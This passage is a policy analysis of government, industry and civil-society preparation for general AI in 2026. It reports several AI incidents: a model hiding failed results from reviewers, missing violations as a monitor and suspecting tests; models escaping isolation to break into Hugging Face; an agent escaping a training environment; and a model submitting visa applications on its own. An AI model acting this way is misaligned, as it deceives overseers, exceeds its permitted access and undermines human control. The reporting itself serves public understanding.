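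Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, which do not include jobs or incomes: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models.

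Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, security breaches and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Trump has called the September agreement "morally binding". It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident, beyond embarrassment and perhaps the loss of government contracts.

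### Britain's change of emphasis

In Britain, the official emphasis moved from growth to safety in about four months. The AI Taskforce of July 2026 is meant to improve public services and raise growth. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) compares it to the Vaccines Taskforce, the small unit that reported directly to the prime minister and obtained Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison is a little optimistic, because the earlier unit had one well-defined product to deliver, while the new one has to change how the whole public sector works.

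The July reorganisation did help with preparation in another way, by giving the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at Cabinet meetings and moving responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the prime minister's department. The institute tests advanced models, and its staff can now report a worrying result to the centre of government without going through another ministry.

The measures of 12 October deal more directly with emergencies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government says the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It expects a major incident of this kind could spread faster and further than the emergencies its systems were built for. Mengesha and colleagues had pointed out this gap in August.

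Little of this was finished when the government announced it. Two pilot projects had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems, a real but fairly narrow achievement. Officials were still considering how companies might report near misses and whether to change a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that evade human oversight. The government said it would give details in "the coming months" of support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

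### The letter of 29 November and what followed

At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's directors gave the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a much starker assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

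Some of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued the work its AI agents did on research in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting pay in shares. This shows how heavily OpenAI relies on the agents, but nobody outside the company has audited the figure, and the price of an agent's work is a poor measure of how much the agent speeds up research.

The institute's own tests are more worrying. It found that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases. This rose to 51% when it also saw the model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. In 85% of runs, Astra suspected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently elsewhere. A government that plans to rely on tests, or on AI systems that monitor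 other AI systems, has to allow for both problems.

Burnham repeated the warning the next day in evidence to Parliament's Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He also sent the committee a letter about AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what he announced. A new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, will deal with both opportunities and safety. The latest budget provides £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This adds to £200 million from the last spending review.

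The total of £700 million is a large sum, more than the £424 million Britain spent on Tamiflu before the pandemic. But the published figures do not separate spending on model testing from spending on ordinary cybersecurity, so it is impossible to tell how much of it prepares Britain for general AI. Better cyber defences are a robust measure because they will benefit a hospital however AI develops, though they will not help hospital clerks who lose their jobs.

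An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which forced some of its services offline in late November, made the warning more concrete. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The department would pay benefits to people who lost their jobs to AI, and a system that can pay a million people within a month is of little use if an attacker can stop it when they need it.

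Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill was still before Parliament at the start of December, and the government had agreed only to review whether the rules should apply to its own services.

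Burnham's largest promise, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, depends on other countries. He wants the G20 to agree to it while Britain leads the group in 2027. The compact would commit governments to keep people in control of AI, make developers disclose risks, let independent experts check their work, and direct AI towards public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The leaders' summit that could adopt the compact is in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham admitted the world cannot wait that long to act.

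This was a quick response by government standards, and it came from a public body that could test the models itself. But Britain had not said beforehand which test results would lead to which actions. The new Cabinet committee will be more useful if it settles that before the next letter arrives. The Institute for Government, a think tank, still sees plenty to do, and in December it published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

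### Duties to report incidents

A few laws already replace some of this goodwill with legal duties. They apply to developers of the most advanced models:

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
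| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The European duty covers general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's RAISE Act places no duty on developers until the new year.

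The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model files visa applications on its own initiative but injures nobody, its developer might have no duty to tell California. Yet officials could learn a great deal from such a case, as aviation safety investigators do from near misses. If Britain goes ahead with near-miss reporting, it could cover cases that the American state laws leave out.

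None of these laws requires a government to do anything about job losses or to be ready for the arrival of general AI.

### The European Union, China and Singapore

The EU has the most detailed AI law of any large economy, but it does not appear to have a body like the Pentagon's committee with a legal duty to plan for general AI. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026.

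The main European response has been to build more computing capacity. When EU leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI in November 2026, von der Leyen described plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These centres may give Europe more control over the AI it uses, but they will not help a finance ministry decide what to do if income tax revenue falls. The preparedness report proposed by Negele and colleagues could examine questions of that sort.

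China's leaders mentioned general AI earlier than most. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing it and preventing risks. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots, so the statement is weak evidence of a plan for machines that can do most human work. Two years later President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. These are the right components, but Xi's statement does not show how far officials have got with them, and outsiders have few ways to find out.

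Singapore has concentrated on research. In 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants, including researchers from the United States and China, who agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research. These include ways to keep control of very capable systems and to make society more resilient to them. A small state can do this without a frontier developer or a large budget, and other countries can use the results. But the document is guidance for scientists, and Singapore's ministries would still need their own plans for jobs, schools and emergencies.

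### The United Nations

The UN's most direct work on general AI comes from a panel that Jerome Glenn chairs for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The council is a group of former presidents of the assembly, who can advise governments but cannot commit them to anything.

The panel looked at what could go wrong if countries fail to regulate AGI. According to Glenn, the dangers include new weapons, attacks on infrastructure, extreme concentrations of power, and an irreversible loss of control. The panel also counts the loss of AGI's benefits as a danger. A badly managed transition could deprive people of cures and higher incomes.

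Existing UN agreements mostly leave general AI out. The General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States proposed one on safe systems, and China proposed one on helping countries develop their skills. Glenn calls them good beginnings but says neither deals with managing general AI. The UN also has a new scientific panel on AI, whose expertise Glenn wants to use in his proposed observatory.

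People often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for a UN agency on general AI. Glenn accepts the comparison only in part, because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code and physicists understand how nuclear reactions occur. Another difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium but have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to general AI. They could count chips and data centres, but that would measure only the means of building it.

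On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit in Britain, which might help if diplomats can use the same draft for both. A year is very short for a treaty, given Glenn's earlier estimate of at least ten years, but it may be enough to agree on shared definitions and a list of contacts.

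### Washington, Beijing and Paris

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any other, because most of the best models come from these two countries. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the channel could help the two governments quickly establish that it was not an attack, but only if officials on each end knew what their own companies' systems were doing.

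The next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen in November, produced less. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. The spoken promise is better than nothing, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

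Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement does not cover some of the most important developers.

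### How much readiness this adds up to

Sorting the main items by what already existed in early December 2026 makes the record look more modest than the announcements do:

| Item | What existed | What was still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI futures committee | A legal duty to set it up and hold meetings | Public evidence of its work, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Leaders, a charter and a first meeting | A reporting system and a policy, due by 12 February 2027 |
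| American access to models before release | A request to developers | Any duty to agree |
| British response to incidents with AI agents | Early work by two expert bodies | Procedures and near-miss reporting |
| British cybersecurity law | A bill in Parliament | Its passage |
| UN framework and Manchester Compact | Proposals | Agreement, at best in late 2027 |
| US-China incident channel | An announcement | Proof that it works in an emergency |

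Governments have made the most progress on expertise and monitoring. Britain can test advanced models and has put the testers close to the prime minister, while the EU and California can require developers to report some incidents. Emergency powers are less developed, and these plans include almost no economic protection. This order is partly reasonable, since a dangerous model could do harm before general AI changes the job market. But payment systems and taxes take a long time to set up, so leaving them until last is risky.

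The public record can make governments look better prepared than they are, because they publicise new bodies but rarely announce when one stops meeting, as the Pentagon's older council did for months. It can also make them look less prepared, because they keep some military and intelligence plans secret. Ordinary institutions may matter more than new bodies or secret plans, as central banks did in the financial crisis, and someone searching for new crisis committees would have missed them.

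The number of committees a country has set up is a poor guide to whether it could cope with an AI emergency. Its government would learn more by running an unannounced drill and timing how long a developer's report of an escaped AI agent takes to reach an official who can order a cloud company to shut the agent down. The first attempt might go badly, but the government would find out which contacts don't respond.

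## What developers, funders, employers, unions and schools have done

Most of these government arrangements work only if developers cooperate, and developers have said for years how they intend to behave. OpenAI published its plan, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT, so the plan can now be compared with almost four years of the company's conduct.

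### OpenAI's plan of 2023

OpenAI's firmest promise was to release successively more powerful systems gradually and learn from each one. It reasoned that a slow transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. It said it would change this approach significantly if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

OpenAI used weaker language about outside checks and slowing down. It thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It wrote that at some point it "may be important" to get an independent review before training starts, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. It also expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, partly to "give society enough time to adapt". OpenAI set no dates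 or penalties for any of this, so it is hard to show that the company broke its word.

The plan also relied on OpenAI's unusual cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to reduce the temptation to release something dangerous for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. This type of company has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

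OpenAI kept releasing models step by step, but in March 2025 its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, accused it of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) also quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, warning that gradual release may expose the world to harmful abilities before a developer has dealt with them. A more careful developer can start with a small group of testers and widen access only after studying the results.

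During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, two of the company's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were attempting cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and OpenAI had not yet released one of them. Gradual release gives people time to get used to products, but it does not protect against harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

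### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI responded by slowing down, the part of the 2023 plan that many people would have least expected it to carry out alone. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company first paused some testing of an unreleased model called Astra. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the models it was preparing to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

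OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for pausing: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI paused again in September, stopping both training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

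OpenAI had stopped expensive work even though it had strong rivals and no law required it to. But OpenAI alone decided when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to continue, and outsiders cannot check what the pauses cost. By early December a version of Astra was among the strongest models available to the public. Two weeks may be enough to secure a research laboratory, but they hardly help a ministry that needs two years to build a benefits system.

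### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and deployment, as GovAI explains. The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

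Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Around that time, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

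Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and a chapter with a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work. An appendix covers the company's commitments in relation to competitors. Anthropic also writes risk reports, under rules that cover outside review and redactions. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July, or about every five weeks. Outsiders can follow the changes in a public changelog, but a government that relied on one of the commitments in its own plan could find that commitment removed a month later.

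The company's reason for dropping the pledge has some force. Suppose the leading developer pauses for *p* months while its nearest rival, *g* months behind, carries on. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives later by at most

$$\text{time gained}=\min(p,\,g)$$

If one company pauses for a year and its rival is three months behind, society gains at most three months to prepare, which is less time than most laws take to pass. If both companies pause, society gains the full year.

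In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped pledge. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

OpenAI's pauses weaken Anthropic's defence a little. They suggest that a leading company can stop for a few weeks to fix a specific problem without losing its position, even if it cannot stop alone for a year. A promise to make short pauses for specific repairs would be easier to keep than the one Anthropic gave up.

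### Requests for a joint slowdown

Many employees of frontier AI companies want a joint slowdown to be possible. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

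They want the option to buy time but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to use that option. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that the effort would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar appeal that month. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him as saying that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the brain's cognitive abilities, is "probably only a few short years away". He called for some form of regulation in the "precious window" before then. Google DeepMind's in-house institute has also published the essay on economic policy discussed earlier, so the company has at least begun to say what governments should do about incomes as well as safety.

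In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei's plan starts with the companies, then brings in democratic governments and eventually authoritarian ones. He admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

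The most concrete part would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could watch safety work from the inside. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. It goes further than the audits OpenAI had in mind in 2023, since an auditor who sees only a finished model can miss what happened during training. The main weakness is that the public may see little of what the evaluators learn, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic suggest.

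Competition law was an obstacle to the rest of the plan, because it normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a better product. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the US government, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a suit, filed by 21 September, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

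Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few large firms legally allowed to agree on the speed of research could use the agreement to keep out newcomers. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid this problem, since no company would need permission to coordinate. President Trump showed little interest in such a law at the time and said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

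### What OpenAI proposes on the pace of development

OpenAI has discussed the pace of AI development since at least November 2025, when it wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving systems. Its 2026 policy papers cover pace in less detail than almost any other topic.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its safety practices match the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework built on state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a resilience plan across the US government. The center would test models, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that it could not block a release.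 Anthropic, which had given up its own promise to pause, published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. That plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, somewhat as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

By 21 September OpenAI was calling for shared international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. But the first goal listed in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, the step that would make it most urgent to control how fast AI advances. OpenAI responds that people should remain involved as AI improves itself, and that such a researcher can help with safety. In another paper, OpenAI argues that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

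The second part of OpenAI's series on democratic governance is mostly about cyber defence. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. The third of three aims is "pacing the frontier". OpenAI wants developers to act together on this while governments change developers' incentives, help with monitoring and encourage other countries to join. It promised concrete proposals "soon".

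OpenAI's clearest statement on the pace of AI development so far is *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

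To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word-pieces, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores.

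Perplexity is easy to calculate and, unlike an exam score, remains informative once models get every answer right. But two systems can have the same perplexity and very different abilities, for example if one works alone for a minute and the other is a team of a thousand copies that can search the web for a week. The score also depends on the text the developer uses. It is not well suited to comparing models with people, because language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word.

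The post also does not give a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules, as Constantin notes. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. Until someone sets a numerical limit and appoints a body to check compliance, governments cannot count on this commitment to give them more time to prepare.

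### Money for preparing society

The same companies also fund some of the research on what everyone else should do. In April 2026 OpenAI released *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) describes as a set of suggestions for dealing with AI's risks. In August OpenAI chose 14 projects run by independent organisations to receive grants for work on economic opportunity and society's resilience. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, the recipients are supposed to test and challenge the company's ideas as well as build on them.

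Anthropic's $200 million for trials and evaluations is the largest sum from a developer that is clearly meant for economic preparation. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, but it covers research on diseases and technical protection against the dangers of AI, so the total doesn't show how much will go to preparing society.

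Foundations not backed by AI companies matter more for independent work. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. An even split would give each subject $20 million a year, which could pay for several good research centres but not for a national trial of income support. General AI is not the programme's main subject, but a study of how workers cope with today's AI could still help with later plans.

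### Plans for today's tools and plans for general AI

Employers, unions and schools have adopted many policies on AI. One way to tell whether a policy prepares for general AI is to ask what people would do under it once a machine could do the whole job.

Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These rules deal with a present problem, which is that a child who lets a chatbot write an essay may not learn to write.

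The bans may be justified for that reason, and a district that gave every pupil a chatbot would be no better prepared for general AI. Neither policy helps a school decide what to teach, or how to motivate teenagers, if qualifications no longer lead to jobs. A district could begin by asking which subjects it would keep if no employer cared about them. It could also work out how to pay teachers if local tax revenue fell.

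Teachers' unions have concentrated on training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train 400,000 teachers in AI over five years, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, or less than $60 per teacher. The training has some value whenever general AI arrives, but its main purpose is to help teachers use current products.

Universities face the same problem as schools, but over a shorter period. Ohio State University decided in 2025 that every student, starting with the class of 2029, should learn to use AI in their own field. This is sensible if graduates go on to work alongside AI, but the skill will be worth little to employers if AI can do most of the work in a field by the time students graduate.

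Professional rules are often based on the assumption that a professional's judgement is better than a machine's. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to check the output of generative AI as closely as the tool and the task require. Lawyers can do this as long as they can recognise the AI's mistakes. Once AI is usually right where the lawyer is wrong, checking may add cost and even errors, and the profession will have to decide whether clients still need a human who is legally responsible.

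A contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers on the American east coast comes closer to a plan for general AI, although its negotiators were concerned with cranes. It bans fully automated equipment until September 2030, however capable the machines become, so the ban would hold even if general AI arrived in 2028. But it protects only the workers it covers, and only until it expires. A union that expected general AI could use the time before then to negotiate what members would receive if employers later automated the ports, such as a share of the savings or an early pension.

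Walmart has been unusually open among employers about its staffing numbers. In September 2025 it said that it expected to keep its workforce at about 2.1 million for three years while the company grew, and that AI would change every job. Three years is a long horizon for a staffing plan and leaves time to arrange retraining, but it is too short to show what Walmart would do if it could run its offices with a tenth of the people. Companies have some reason to keep plans for such deep cuts private, because staff who read them might leave, so the absence of a published plan is weak evidence that none exists.

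### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that the public supports preparing for general AI, which will make it easier for politicians and union leaders to do so. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey by Sargent and colleagues that spring also found strong support for monitoring the most capable systems.

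People can support safety rules without expecting general AI. They may want rules because of scams, deepfakes or stolen data and still think that machines will never do most jobs. Even AI researchers give very different dates for AGI depending on how the question is worded, and ordinary respondents, who may never have heard the term, are unlikely to be more consistent. Pollsters would do better to describe an event, such as a company replacing nearly all its office staff with AI, and ask how likely it is by 2035 and by 2050.

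These polls show even less clearly what people would give up. Gallup's question does include a trade-off, slower development, but most respondents would not notice any loss from it. Preparation also needs taxes. A programme costing $65 billion a year comes to about $500 for each of America's roughly 130 million households, and nobody in the survey had to decide whether it was worth that much.

A better survey would randomly divide people into groups and tell each group a different price. Suppose 80% support a programme when the question names no price, 60% at $100 a year and 30% at $500. The 80% figure would then be a poor guide to how people would vote on the $500 version. Even the 30% figure might be too high, because respondents don't have to pay, and economists who compare such answers with real payments usually find that people say they would pay more than they actually do.

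What people say they would pay also depends on the alternatives they consider. A respondent who would pay $100 to prepare for general AI might also say they would pay $100 each for hospitals, flood defences and the police, then object to a tax bill of $400. A union ballot on giving up half a percentage point of a pay rise in return for guaranteed retraining would be better evidence than any of these polls, because members would be bound by the result.
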